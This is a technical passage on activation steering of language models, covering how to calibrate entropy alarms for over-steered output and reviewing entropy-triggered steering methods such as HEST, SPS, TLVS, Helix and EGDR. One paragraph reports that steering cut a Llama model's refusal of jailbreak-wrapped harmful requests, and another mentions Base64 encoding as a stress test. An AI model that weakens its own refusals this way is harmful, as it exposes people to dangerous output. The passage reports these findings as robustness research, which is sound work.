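A model can lose ability and still get a good coherence score, and only a test of the task itself would reveal the loss. When Herbster and colleagues used one of their methods to steer Llama toward honesty, the judge rated coherence at 87 out of 100, but accuracy on the MMLU exam fell from 82.2% to 65.8% at the same steering strength. The method was meant to leave harmless text alone, but activations from ordinary questions fell on the wrong side of its threshold, so it steered those as well.

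### Expected readings for each failure

In the table, E marks readings with some experimental support, often from a single study or from unsteered models, and R marks those that rest on reasoning alone. The cross-entropy row includes results reported as perplexity.

| Measure | Flattening into gibberish | Repetition | Early stopping | Fluent drift or wrong answer | Successful steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
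| Entropy | High (R) | Low (E) | Normal (R) | Normal (R) | Normal or high (E) |
| KL from the unsteered model on the same text | High (R) | High at first, then low (R) | High only at the last step (R) | Below the veto in one case (E) | Raised (E) |
| Cross-entropy under the unsteered model | High (E) | Low or high (E) | Normal (R) | High at the change of subject, then normal (R) | Low or high (E) |
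| Activation distance | High (R) | High (E) | Unclear (R) | Unclear (R) | Normal or high (E) |
| Repetition rate | Low (R) | High (E) | Low (R) | Normal (R) | Near the unsteered rate (E) |
| Similarity to the prompt | Low (R) | High or low, depending on the phrase (R) | Often low (R) | Low for drift, high for some wrong answers (R) | Slightly lower (R) |
| LLM judge | Low coherence (E) | Low coherence (E) | Low if a sentence breaks off (R) | Low relevance for drift (E) | High coherence (E) |

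## Setting and testing an alarm threshold

An operator has to derive an entropy alarm's limits from the model and the prompts that the alarm will monitor.

1. Collect prompts of each type that the model will handle, such as factual questions, stories and code. Reserve some of the prompts and some of the steering vectors for the final test.
2. Generate answers without steering, using the same sampling settings as in normal use, and record the entropy at every step.
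3. Steer with the remaining vectors, raising the strength in small steps until the text clearly breaks down.
4. Label every answer separately for the trait, coherence, relevance and repetition.
5. Run the steered and unsteered models over the same answers and compute the paired changes in entropy.
6. Set an upper and a lower limit on the entropy of the steered model as it generates.
7. Fix the limits and test them on the reserved prompts and vectors.

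The paired changes show whether a steering vector itself raises entropy, lowers it or leaves it unchanged. If over-steered and successful answers have similar paired changes and similar entropy during generation, no entropy threshold will separate them.

The sweep needs small steps because a small increase in steering strength can ruin the text. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) steered Gemma-2-9B toward explaining things by analogy. With the raw steering vector, a strength of 1 worked, but at 2 the word "Imagine" dominated the answer, which fell into a loop. A sweep in whole-number steps would have skipped all the strengths between 1 and 2.

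### Labelling the answers

An LLM judge can supply most of the labels if someone checks a sample. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) used Gemma 3 12B to score each answer from 0 to 100 for the concept and for coherence, and the researchers checked several hundred scores by hand. They averaged the two scores to rate the steering. For an alarm, the scores have to stay separate, because an answer that just repeats wedding words could score 100 for the concept and 0 for coherence, which gives the same average as an answer that scores 50 for both. The coherence cutoff also has to be set for the particular judge, because some judges give higher scores than others. Jafari and colleagues' two judges differed in this way.

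For repetition, a formula takes less compute than a judge and is easier to reproduce. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) flags a text if it contains at least eight four-word sequences and at least half of them are repeats. If a judge is used, it also helps to tell it what not to flag. *Agent MechSuits* tells its judge not to count a clear refusal, or a short output that ends in a complete sentence, as collapse. Without such instructions, the judge could mistake an appropriate refusal for over-steering.

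One repetition check is not enough, because each check can miss damage that another finds. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) found this when they steered Qwen3-1.7B in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*. Their standard detector flags answers that are under 20 characters, repeat a word six times in a row, or contain a long run of a single character. In one setting it flagged none of 96 answers, yet only 12 of them had a reasonable variety of words and no repeated five-word sequence, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. In another setting, average word variety was 95% of normal, but the detector flagged 31% of answers.

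*ECHO* (2026) reports similar gaps for models that had collapsed during preference training, which teaches a model to favour answers that people prefer. A repetition measure caught a loop that affected 96% of one model's samples, but it missed text that kept changing its wording and text that drew on a cluster of related words without repeating any of them.

### Why one limit does not transfer

Typical entropy differs between models, as in Becker and colleagues' results, and between types of text. For Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an upper limit of 1 nat would flag more than half of the steps on web text. But on the model's own chat answers, the median entropy could rise tenfold without reaching that limit.

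Entropy can also rise over a long text, so a limit taken from the first 100 steps may be too low by step 800.

An operator can convert each entropy to a percentile among unsteered entropies for the same model, prompt type and part of the answer. An entropy of 1 nat might be at the 40th percentile early in a story and at the 99th midway through a computer program. This puts all prompts on one scale, but the operator has to collect enough unsteered text for each combination of model, prompt type and part of the answer.

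### The upper and lower limits

Unsteered answers are a good starting point for the limits, but they are the wrong group for controlling false alarms, because the model is always steered in use and successful steering can itself raise entropy. The final limits should therefore not flag successfully steered answers.

Suppose we have 1,000 successfully steered answers, each to a different prompt. For each answer, we find the highest average entropy over any 20 consecutive steps. We then sort the 1,000 results from lowest to highest and use the 976th as the upper limit, so 24 answers exceed it. If new answers come from the same kind of prompts, the chance that a successful one exceeds the limit is at most 25 in 1,001, or 2.5%.

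For the lower limit, we find each answer's lowest average over 50 consecutive steps and use the 25th smallest result, which again gives a false-alarm rate of at most 2.5%. We use a longer window here because a loop stands out only as a long run of low values. The two limits together wrongly flag at most 5% of successful answers.

The lower limit may be almost zero, because entropy can stay close to zero for 50 steps when a successful answer quotes a text or writes routine code. In that case the limit catches only the most predictable loops, and a repetition formula is more useful.

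### How false alarms add up

It is tempting to set the upper limit at the 99th percentile of single steps, so that each ordinary step has a 1% chance of a false alarm. But an answer has many steps. If they are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 200 steps is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ = 0.87

To bring the chance of a false alarm in a 200-step answer down to 5%, the rate per step has to fall to 0.026%, or about one step in 3,900. Estimating such a low rate takes a lot of text, since 2,000 answers of that length would contain only about 100 false alarms.

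Another option is to keep the 1% limit but sound the alarm only after several high steps in a row. In the second column of numbers below, a high step has a 50% chance of being followed by another, though 1% of steps are still high overall.

| Alarm triggers after | False alarms in 200 steps, independent | False alarms in 200 steps, correlated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 high step | 87% | 64% |
| 2 in a row | 2% | 40% |
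| 3 in a row | 0.02% | 22% |
| 5 in a row | Below 0.001% | 6% |

Correlation between steps somewhat lowers the false-alarm rate of the single-step alarm, because high-entropy steps cluster in fewer answers. It greatly raises the rate for the other rules. Requiring two high-entropy steps in a row would rarely cause false alarms if steps were independent, but with correlation it causes them in 40% of answers.

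A moving average has the same weakness. If steps are independent, the average of 20 has a standard deviation 0.22 times that of a single step. If each step has a correlation of 0.5 with the next, and the correlation halves with each further step, the figure is 0.37. An operator who assumes independence and sets the limit three standard deviations above the mean expects a false alarm in 0.13% of windows. With the correlation, the rate is about 3.6%. (Both rates assume bell-shaped averages. Entropy is so skewed that the real rates could be quite different.)

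Setting the limits from whole answers, as above, avoids these calculations because the recorded answers already include any correlation. This method requires answers of similar length.

Averaging also hides short spikes. If one step has an entropy of 5 nats and the other 19 have 0.3, the average is only 0.54. For a small but lasting rise, a cumulative sum can be more sensitive:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + eₜ − k)

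where eₜ is the entropy at step t minus its usual value there, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. Suppose k is 0.2 and the alarm triggers when S reaches 3. A lasting rise of 0.5 nats adds 0.3 per step and triggers the alarm after ten steps. A single spike of 2 nats raises S to 1.8, and it returns to zero after nine ordinary steps.

### An example with 1,000 answers

In this invented test, 100 of 1,000 answers are over-steered. The alarm catches 60 of them and wrongly flags 45 of the other 900.

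| | Over-steered | Not over-steered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 60 | 45 | 105 |
| No alarm | 40 | 855 | 895 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The alarm detects 60% of the over-steered answers and has a false-alarm rate of 5%. Of its 105 alarms, 60 (57%) are correct. Its overall accuracy is 91.5%, compared with 90% for never raising an alarm.

The share of correct alarms depends on how common over-steering is. Suppose 10 answers in 1,000 are over-steered, and the alarm catches 60% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It then flags 6 over-steered answers and about 50 others, so 11% of its alarms are correct. A test set drawn from a sweep contains many more over-steered answers than normal use would, so it overstates the share of alarms that will be correct in normal use.

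Sorting the 40 misses by type shows what to change. These figures are also invented.

| Failure | Answers | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattening into gibberish | 40 | 36 | 4 |
| Repetition | 30 | 21 | 9 |
| Early stopping | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Fluent drift | 20 | 3 | 17 |

Lowering the upper limit could catch at most four more gibberish answers, and it would cause more false alarms. Early stopping and fluent drift account for 27 of the misses. A length check and a relevance judge would help more with those than any change to the limits.

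With 100 over-steered answers, the 95% confidence interval for the share caught runs from 50% to 69%, assuming that the answers are independent. Several answers to the same prompt are not independent. In one experiment, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured a rate of 87.5% using 12 answers to each of eight prompts. The usual interval was 79% to 93%, but resampling whole prompts instead of single answers widened it to 77% to 97%.

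### Unseen prompts and vectors

A final test on the same kind of prompts can miss serious failures. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé steered models to refuse fewer harmless requests, and included examples of harmful requests that the models should still refuse. Steering an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a difference-of-means vector lowered its safety score on plain harmful requests only from 0.97 to 0.93, but lowered it from 0.55 to 0.27 when the requests included jailbreak text. Fluency hardly changed, so an entropy alarm would probably have missed the problem.

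*FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) stress-tests steering by choosing a strength on calibration data, then keeping it fixed while changing the prompts. The changes include assigning the model a role, relabelling the options, translating questions into Chinese, and encoding them in Base64, which turns text into strings of letters, digits and a few symbols. One method for steering Llama-2-13B-Chat on refusal questions kept 98% of its effect on average but only 65% with Base64, so it failed the benchmark, which requires at least 80% in the worst case.

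All of these tests use multiple-choice questions, so they don't include labels for whether free text is coherent. But an operator could make the same changes to open-ended prompts and check how often the alarm triggers on good answers. The highest false-alarm rate for any one change matters more than the average, because operators may switch the alarm off if it gives constant false alarms on one type of prompt.

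A new steering vector can break text in ways that earlier vectors did not. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen compared three kinds of steering that changed the length and direction of Qwen's activations by nearly the same amount. When they suppressed three related features together, 7 of 72 answers kept the form of a recipe or set of instructions but replaced the content with meaningless codes. Suppressing one feature did this in 1 of 90 answers, and random vectors did it in 6 of 2,400. A limit that works for one vector may fail for another of the same strength, and it is useful to include random vectors in the test.

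### Comparing entropy with other measures

Testing whether entropy is worth using requires comparing four alarms on the same answers: entropy alone, KL divergence alone, repetition alone, and all three combined. People or an LLM judge should label the answers without knowing the steering strength. No published study appears to have made this comparison on steered text.

The alarms should all have the same false-alarm rate, say 5%, so that they can be compared by how many over-steered answers they catch. If the combined alarm triggers whenever any of the three measures crosses its limit, and each measure has an independent 5% false-alarm rate, the combined rate is about 14%. Lowering each measure's rate to about 1.7% would bring the combined rate back to 5%. A small classifier trained on the calibration answers might combine the measures better.

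Entropy should also be compared with a fifth competitor, steering strength. Stronger steering does more damage on average, so any measure that changes with strength will appear to predict damage. But the operator already knows the strength, so entropy is useful only if it can tell good answers from bad ones at the same strength, or for a new vector whose safe range is unknown.

The comparison should also record when each alarm triggers. A repetition check can't trigger until a phrase has appeared several times, while entropy might rise earlier. KL divergence requires extra computation at every step, so it should detect enough additional failures to justify that computation.

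Researchers should fix the rules before generating the test answers, and then read what the rules select. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen did both when they searched 50 features for coherent changes of style. Their rule selected one feature, but the answers steered with it were just words separated by commas, such as ", I, as, have, no". The repetition detector passed these answers because no word appeared twice in a row.

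### Choosing the strength in two steps

The sweep also provides the data for choosing a steering strength. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest doing this in two steps but do not test the procedure.

1. Find α⋆, the largest strength before the model clearly degenerates. Signs of degeneration include probability concentrating on a few tokens, or output that hardly depends on the prompt.
2. Between 0 and α⋆, choose the strength that makes the trait most common while staying within a quality budget, such as a maximum increase in cross-entropy.

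Entropy is most useful in the first step. Low entropy can reveal concentration on a few tokens. To check whether the output still depends on the prompt, we can take the next-token distributions for many different prompts and calculate

D = (entropy of the average distribution) − (average of the entropies)

This is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when every prompt gives the same distribution and at most log M for M prompts. Suppose one prompt gives "yes" a probability of 90% and "no" 10%, and another gives the reverse. The average distribution is 50–50, with an entropy of 0.693 nats, and each prompt's distribution has an entropy of 0.325 nats, so D is 0.368 nats. If strong steering makes both prompts give "joy" 90% and "happy" 10%, the average entropy is still 0.325 nats, but D falls to zero.

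The table shows an invented sweep with 50 prompts.

| α | Answers with the trait | Increase in cross-entropy (nats) | D (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 40% | 0.03 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 75% | 0.12 | 1.8 |
| 6 | 90% | 0.30 | 1.3 |
| 8 | 97% | 1.20 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 98% | 3.00 | 0.02 |

If we require D to stay above half its unsteered value, α⋆ is 6. If we allow 0.15 nats for cross-entropy, the best strength in the table is 4. If we had chosen the strength that produces the most of the trait, we would have picked 10, where the answers barely depend on the question.

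The formal rule in Ding and colleagues' benchmark is to choose the steering strength that gives the best control and measure other abilities afterwards, with no budget for losses in those abilities. For one type of vector on Llama-2-7B-Chat, the chosen strength lowered accuracy by 20 percentage points on RACE, a reading test, and by 14 points on MMLU.

The choice of text for the quality budget also matters. Taimeskhanov and colleagues use existing web text, so the model cannot improve its score by writing a loop. It can do so if the budget instead uses the cross-entropy of the steered answers under the unsteered model. In Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's search, the comma-separated words scored 1.3 to 1.5 times the unsteered level, within a limit of 2 times. A genuine change of voice scored 6.8 times and failed, although most of those answers also recycled phrases.

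## Using entropy to control steering during generation

A program can use entropy as a trigger or a brake to adjust steering while the model is still writing. With a trigger, the program measures entropy before an intervention to decide whether, or how strongly, to steer. With a brake, it measures entropy after the intervention and weakens the steering if the distribution has become too flat. Becker and colleagues' warning about high entropy is a reason to use a brake, but none of the methods described below tests one. They all use entropy as a trigger, or as a limit that loosens when entropy is high. EnSToM also uses entropy as a trigger, since it sets the steering strength before adding the vector.

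### HEST: editing only where the model hesitates

Zhang and colleagues developed Hyperbolic Entropy Steering (HEST) for mathematical problems. The preceding text almost determines most tokens of a solution, so adding a steering vector at every token mostly disturbs steps that were already right. HEST steers only at what the researchers call hesitation points, the positions where entropy exceeds a threshold θ.

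1. The model reads the latest token, and the program computes the entropy of the next-token distribution.
2. If the entropy is at or below θ, the model writes the most likely token and moves on.
3. If the entropy is above θ, the program deletes this position from the model's memory of the text and edits the activation h at one middle layer.
4. The model processes the same token again with the edited activation, and writes the most likely token from the new distribution.

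Rerunning the token in step 4 matters because entropy usually drops right after a hesitation point. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the median entropy was 1.23 nats at hesitation points and 0.075 nats one position later. An edit made one token late would usually be applied where entropy was already low.

A probe, a small network trained on the model's activations from 100 solved problems, sets the direction of the edit. It places each activation in a hyperbolic space, where the available room grows exponentially with distance from the centre. Its only training label is next-token entropy, and it learns to place low-entropy activations closer than high-entropy ones to a particular point on the edge of the space. HEST moves the activation's position in this space a fixed distance toward that point, then searches for the change in h that produces the move.

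Zhang and colleagues do not report entropy after this edit, so we don't know whether it fell as expected. They logged all 4,426 edits in one set of solutions and found that the activations had moved the intended distance in the probe's space. But this may not have lowered the entropy, because Asvin G. and Lindsey found that steering along a direction that tracks upcoming entropy barely changed the entropy.

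The table shows accuracy on MATH-500 and on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 grade-school problems. The last column gives results for a difference-of-means vector built from the same hesitant and confident activations and added at every token.

| Model and test | θ (nats) | No steering | HEST | Vector at every token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH-500 | 1.0 | 74.2% | 76.0% | 70.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, GSM8K | 1.0 | 84.8% | 85.4% | 84.2% |
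| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 2.0 | 50.8% | 52.0% | 38.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 1.4 | 84.6% | 84.3% | 80.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 1.0 | 84.0% | 84.8% | 82.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GSM8K | 0.8 | 95.4% | 95.6% | 95.0% |

HEST improved accuracy in five of the six cases, but only slightly. It corrected 88 wrong answers and made 63 right ones wrong. The researchers chose the size of the edit using the 1.5-billion-parameter model's test scores. On the other two models, HEST corrected 49 answers and made 40 wrong. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 40% of the time.

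The vector in the last column is also a poor comparison because on MATH-500 it was about five times as large as a typical HEST edit. A separate test on the 1.5-billion-parameter model kept the size of the edit nearly constant and varied only its position. Accuracy on MATH-500 was 76.0% with edits at hesitation points, 74.0% at every token and 73.8% at the start of each paragraph. This is better evidence that entropy identifies useful places to intervene, though it comes from one model and one test.

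The direction of the edit seems to matter less than its position. With the same trigger and a similar edit size, a fixed vector also reached 76.0% on MATH-500, though it did slightly worse than HEST on GSM8K. Even moving away from the confident region gave 74.6%, a little above no steering. In most problems that HEST corrected, the first token to change was only a choice of wording.

Always adding more steering when entropy is high can do harm if high entropy is frequent. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, high-entropy tokens were about twice as dense on the harder OlympiadBench as on MATH-500. HEST made 20 edits per solution on OlympiadBench, compared with 9 on MATH-500, and OlympiadBench accuracy fell from 41.4% to 40.0%.

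Some of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's steered solutions repeated themselves until they reached the 3,072-token limit, and they kept triggering edits. On MATH-500, the 13 solutions that reached the limit contained 62% of all edits. They averaged about 2,400 edits each, so entropy was above the threshold at roughly three quarters of their steps. On GSM8K, that share of steps was about nine tenths.

Unlike most repetition, these loops did not have low entropy. HEST always picks the most likely token, so a loop can continue as long as the same tokens remain the most likely, even if their probabilities are modest. The edits were probably not the cause. In unsteered solutions to MATH-500, the same model averaged 63 tokens above 2 nats per solution, although 89% of solutions had no more than ten, so a few must have had high entropy at hundreds of steps.

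HEST's only protection against a runaway answer is a length limit of 3,072 tokens. If a steered solution reaches that limit, the program discards it and uses the unsteered answer. A limit on the entropy after each edit might have stopped some of these solutions much earlier.

### Scaling the strength with entropy

HEST either makes an edit of a fixed size or makes none. *Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance* describes a method, SPS, that also adjusts the strength of the edit. SPS is meant to make a model try more varied solutions across several attempts at a problem.

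The steering vectors come from 200 practice problems. At each paragraph break where the model was uncertain, it wrote 32 candidate next paragraphs, and an LLM judge decided which made progress. The method subtracts the average activation of the unhelpful candidates from the activation of a helpful one to get a direction for that situation. It then groups similar situations and stores several vectors for each group.

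When the model solves a new problem, the program checks entropy at each paragraph break.

1. It computes the entropy of the distribution for the first token of the next paragraph.
2. If that entropy is at or below the 80th percentile of the practice entropies, the model continues without steering.
3. If it is higher, the program finds the group of situations closest to the current one and picks one of the group's vectors at random.
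4. It adds the vector at every token of the paragraph, with a strength equal to the entropy's percentile. At the 90th percentile, the strength is 0.90.

Steering starts only above the 80th percentile, so its strength always lies between 0.8 and 1, which makes the scaling close to an on-off switch. The strength also stays fixed until the next paragraph break, so the program cannot adjust it if the text goes wrong mid-paragraph. If the model falls into a loop that contains no paragraph break, the program never checks entropy again.

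The main results cover six mathematics tests. Averaged over the tests, the share of problems that Qwen3-4B solved in at least one of four attempts rose from 72.4% without steering to 79.8% with SPS. For Qwen3-1.7B, it rose from 61.1% to 69.7%. A competing method that raises the sampling temperature at high-entropy positions reached 75.6% and 64.3%, so both ways of using entropy as a trigger helped. (Three of the six tests have only 30 problems each, and they count as much in these averages as the larger ones.)

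SPS differs from the other methods in both its vectors and its use of entropy, so these comparisons don't show how much the entropy scaling contributes. Measuring this contribution would require comparing SPS with the same vectors applied at a fixed strength, such as 0.9.

### Limiting the strength when the model is confident

*Steer Where It Matters* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), by a different group from the one behind HEST, introduces Token-Level Visual-Sensitivity Steering (TLVS) for models that describe images. These models sometimes mention objects that are not in the picture, so TLVS adds vectors that make the model rely more on the image.

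At each token, the program computes the next-token distribution with the image and without it. A large KL divergence between the two means that the image matters for this token, so the method steers harder, up to a maximum strength of 1.5. A cap then limits the strength where the model is confident. The version based on entropy is

cap = λ_min + (λ_max − λ_min) / (1 + exp(−(z − b)/s))

where λ_min and λ_max are the lowest and highest strengths, z is the entropy in standard deviations from its usual value, and b and s set the position and steepness of the curve. The program uses the cap or the strength suggested by the KL divergence, whichever is lower.

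For example, let λ_min be 0, λ_max 1.5, b 0 and s 1, and suppose the strength calculated from the KL divergence is 1.2. If entropy is two standard deviations below its usual value, the cap is 0.18 and the program steers at 0.18. If entropy is two standard deviations above, the cap is 1.32 and the program steers at 1.2.

The cap can only reduce the steering strength, but it rises when the distribution flattens, which is the opposite of what a safeguard against flattening would do. If steering caused the flattening and the program measured the result, the cap would permit more steering. This could happen in practice, because it is likely that the entropy comes from a run that was already steered and that the new strength applies to the next token. *Steer Where It Matters* reports exactly two runs of the model per token, one with the image and one without. That leaves no third run in which to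 apply the new strength to the same token, and because the method steers nearly every layer, it could reuse little of an earlier run.

The published results do not test the entropy cap. By default, instead of entropy, the method measures confidence by a margin, presumably the gap between the two most likely tokens. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, replacing a fixed strength with the full adaptive method lowered the share of answers with invented content from 28.1% to 19.7% and raised coverage of what was in the image from 44.5% to 51.8%. Generation took about twice as long as without steering. The comparison changes both the KL-based strength and the cap, so it does not show the effect of the cap alone.

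### Helix: entropy combined with activation distance

Atkinson (2026), in *Tethered Reasoning*, presents Helix, a method for keeping text coherent at high sampling temperatures. It combines two measures of confidence, one from entropy and one from the distance of the activations from their usual range:

score = β (1 − H / log V) + (1 − β) exp(−D / D_ref)

D is the Mahalanobis distance from activations recorded on factual prompts at a low temperature, and D_ref sets its scale. Atkinson's formula gives the weight β as 0.73 at a sampling temperature of T = 1 and 0.05 at T = 3, so at high temperatures the score depends almost entirely on activation distance.

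Atkinson justifies this shift by arguing that entropy approaches its maximum at T = 3 and no longer carries information. But Helix computes entropy before applying the temperature, so the temperature does not directly flatten the distribution used to calculate it. The average entropy reported for GSM8K at T = 3 is only 0.006.

When the score falls below a threshold, Helix lowers the logit of the most likely token, and lowers it more the further the score falls. The paper calls this steering, although it changes a logit and not the activations. By the earlier rule for pushing a single token, a small reduction in the top logit either raises the entropy or leaves it unchanged. For example, if three tokens have probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, lowering the top logit by 0.5 changes them to 0.38, 0.37 and 0.25 and raises the entropy from 1.03 to 1.08 nats. Helix therefore tends to make a flat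 distribution flatter, and limiting the entropy afterwards would often counteract its effect.

Atkinson tested Helix on a compressed version of IBM's Granite 4.0 H Small. At T = 1, accuracy on GSM8K was 91.8% with Helix and 88.1% without it. At T = 3, accuracy with Helix was still 88.8%, and Helix changed only 2.4% of the tokens. Atkinson gives no score at T = 3 without Helix and describes Granite as built to tolerate high temperatures, so the stability may have little to do with Helix.

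The reported scores do not match the formula either. Each part of the score can be at most 1 and the weights add up to 1, so the score cannot exceed 1. Yet the averages on GSM8K are about 1.6. The program may have used a different scale or formula from the one in the paper. Atkinson, who holds the patent on Helix, has not released the main code, so this is hard to check.

### Two methods called EGDR

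Entropy-Gated Dynamic Rectification and Entropy-Gated Density Routing share the abbreviation EGDR but have little else in common.

Alvi, Shuvo and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Gated Dynamic Rectification for Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, also try to stop models from naming objects that are not in an image. Their steering vector comes from the difference between activations with and without the image. They add it only when its cosine similarity to the current activation is below a threshold, which suggests that the model is relying too little on the image. The threshold is normally 0.094, but it rises to as much as 0.141 if the previous token's distribution had high entropy, so they steer more often.

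Steering more often could help by itself, so Alvi and colleagues included a control that steers equally often without using entropy. The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

| Method | Steps steered | Captions with an invented object |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0% | 53.0% |
| Fixed limit | 21% | 32.0% |
| Higher fixed limit | 58% | 30.5% |
| Limit adjusted by entropy | 58% | 29.0% |

Half of the improvement over the original fixed limit came from steering more often, and the other half came from using entropy to choose when to steer. A gain of 1.5 percentage points is modest, and Alvi and colleagues give no confidence intervals. Even so, this control makes the study more informative about entropy than most of the others.

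The program used the previous token's entropy because it has to make each steering decision before it knows the next distribution. In HEST's mathematical solutions, entropy usually fell close to zero one token after a hesitation, so a trigger with this delay would often react too late. Captions have longer uncertain stretches. Entropy was above the range typical of short, confident answers at 72% of caption steps. The limit stays constant above that range, so the method mostly switched between two limits. When the researchers took the range from captions instead, the method steered less often, at 52% of steps, and invented objects appeared in 28.5% of captions.

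Kalhan, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *The Density of Thought*, use Entropy-Gated Density Routing to improve reasoning. Their steering vector points from prompts that ask for a direct answer toward prompts that ask for step-by-step reasoning. After each token, the program edits the stored keys and values that attention uses for later tokens. It adds the vector at full strength if entropy is more than 1.5 times a reference level, and subtracts it at 30% of full strength if entropy is below 0.6 times that level.

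On 60 problems from GSM8K, Qwen2.5-1.5B solved 31 without the method and 37 with it. The researchers took the reference level from the same 60 problems and also tested five strengths on them, and the highest strength did best. They did not compare the method with an equally strong edit at every token. The paper reports a p-value of 0.019 for the difference in entropy between correct and incorrect solutions, not for the gain in accuracy.

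When entropy is low, this method steers in the opposite direction. This might help end a repetitive loop caused by the original steering, but it could prolong a loop that had another cause or that came from the reversed steering itself.

### Methods that use other signals

Other adaptive methods don't use entropy. An older one, Dynamic Activation Composition (Scalena, Sarti and Nissim, 2024), compares the next-token distributions with and without steering and steers harder where the KL divergence between them is larger, on the assumption that those tokens need steering. A method meant to prevent over-steering would instead reduce steering there.

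In *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026) use the activations themselves to set the steering strength. For each layer, they train a classifier to tell unwanted text, such as toxic language, from ordinary text. The classifier's output, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the full intervention that the program applies to a token at that layer.

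This arrangement can reduce steering at later layers once earlier steering has worked. If the change at layer 10 moves an activation away from the toxic examples, the classifier at layer 11 gives a lower value and the program steers less there. But the classifier detects only whether the unwanted trait is still present, so an activation could stop resembling toxic text and still produce gibberish.

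### Why high entropy can call for more steering or less

The table sets out when each entropy-based method takes its measurement and what it does when entropy is high.

| Method | Entropy measured | Response to high entropy |
|---|---|---|
| HEST (Zhang and colleagues) | Before the edit, at the same token | Edit the activation and rerun the token |
| SPS (*Efficient Reasoning Exploration*) | Before each paragraph | Steer the whole paragraph |
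| TLVS with the entropy cap (*Steer Where It Matters*) | At each token, probably in a steered run | Allow stronger steering |
| Helix (Atkinson) | Before the change, at the same token | Lower the top logit |
| Entropy-Gated Dynamic Rectification (Alvi and colleagues) | At the previous token | Steer more readily |
| Entropy-Gated Density Routing (Kalhan and colleagues) | At the current token, after earlier edits | Push later tokens toward reasoning |

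All of them intervene more, or allow more intervention, when entropy is high. So does Sparse Inference-time Alignment, which changes the output distribution only at uncertain steps. Becker and colleagues' interpretation of high entropy implies that a method should intervene less when entropy is high. Both views can be right if the entropy is measured on different distributions. High entropy before an intervention can mean that the model has several options and a small change could settle the choice, while high entropy afterward can mean that the intervention has spread probability over tokens that do not fit.

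To tell these apart, a program needs both measurements for the same token and the same preceding text. The entropies here are invented.

| Before (nats) | After (nats) | Likely meaning | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.6 | Steering settled an open choice | Keep the strength |
| 1.5 | 2.8 | Steering flattened a distribution that was already broad | Reduce it |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | Steering disturbed a confident prediction | Reduce it, unless the new words fit the trait |
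| 0.1 | 0.1 | Steering had no effect, or replaced one confident prediction with another | Check the KL divergence |

A program given only the "after" column could misclassify the 1.4 nats in the third row as ordinary hesitation. The same error can occur whenever a trigger measures entropy from text or activations that steering has already affected. The program would then steer again in response to damage that earlier steering caused.

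If a program increases steering strength as entropy rises, and steering itself raises entropy, the two can keep pushing each other up. Suppose the unsteered entropy is always 0.5 nats, the program sets the strength equal to the last entropy it measured, and each unit of strength adds k nats to the next measurement. If k is 0.5, entropy rises from 0.5 to 0.75 and then 0.88, and levels off at 1.0. If k is 1.2, it rises from 0.5 to 1.1, 1.8 and 2.7, and continues to rise until the strength reaches its maximum. If steering lowers entropy, so that k is −0.5, entropy settles at 0.33.

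By the covariance rule, k is negative when the vector favours tokens that are already likely and positive when it favours unlikely ones. HEST's edit toward confident activations may well lower entropy, which would make its trigger fairly safe. Using the same trigger with a vector for weddings or joy would be riskier, because such a vector favours words that are often unlikely in context.

### A decoding loop with a trigger and a brake

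A program could combine the two uses of entropy by following these rules at each token.

1. Run the model without the vector. If entropy is above 1 nat, steer this token. Otherwise, leave it alone.
2. To steer, run the model again from the steering layer up with the vector added, and measure the new entropy.
3. Write a token from the steered distribution.
4. If the new entropy is above 2 nats, halve the strength for the next steered token. Otherwise double it, up to a maximum of 4.

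In this invented example, we steer toward weddings, and the text so far is "On Sunday we had".

| Step | Entropy before (nats) | Strength | Entropy after (nats) | Token written | Next strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 4 | 2.4 | marquee | 2 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 2 | 1.5 | and | 4 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 4 | 2.3 | bridal | 2 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 2 | 1.1 | wedding | 4 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 4 | 0.1 | wedding | 4 |

Over the first four steps, the strength alternates between 4 and 2 because the program lowers it when 4 proves too strong, then raises it again when 2 passes the test. The program also responds to the flat distribution at step 1 only after "marquee" is already in the text, where it can disturb what follows.

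At step 5, the distribution collapses to an entropy of 0.1 nats, with a probability of about 98% on "wedding". This entropy is well below the upper limit, so the brake leaves the steering strength at its maximum. Once the text ends in "wedding wedding", the unsteered model may also give another "wedding" a high probability. Entropy before steering could then fall below 1 nat and switch the trigger off. The log would record low entropy and no steering while the model kept repeating the word on its own.

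Leaving a gap between the two limits would stop the swings. If the program raises the strength only when the new entropy is below 1 nat and lowers it only when the entropy is above 2 nats, an entropy of 1.5 nats at step 2 leaves the strength at 2. Changing the strength gradually also helps. *Steer Where It Matters* includes a rule that averages each new strength with the previous one, though it is off by default. Neither change detects the collapse. Detecting it requires a lower limit on entropy over many steps or a check for repeated phrases.

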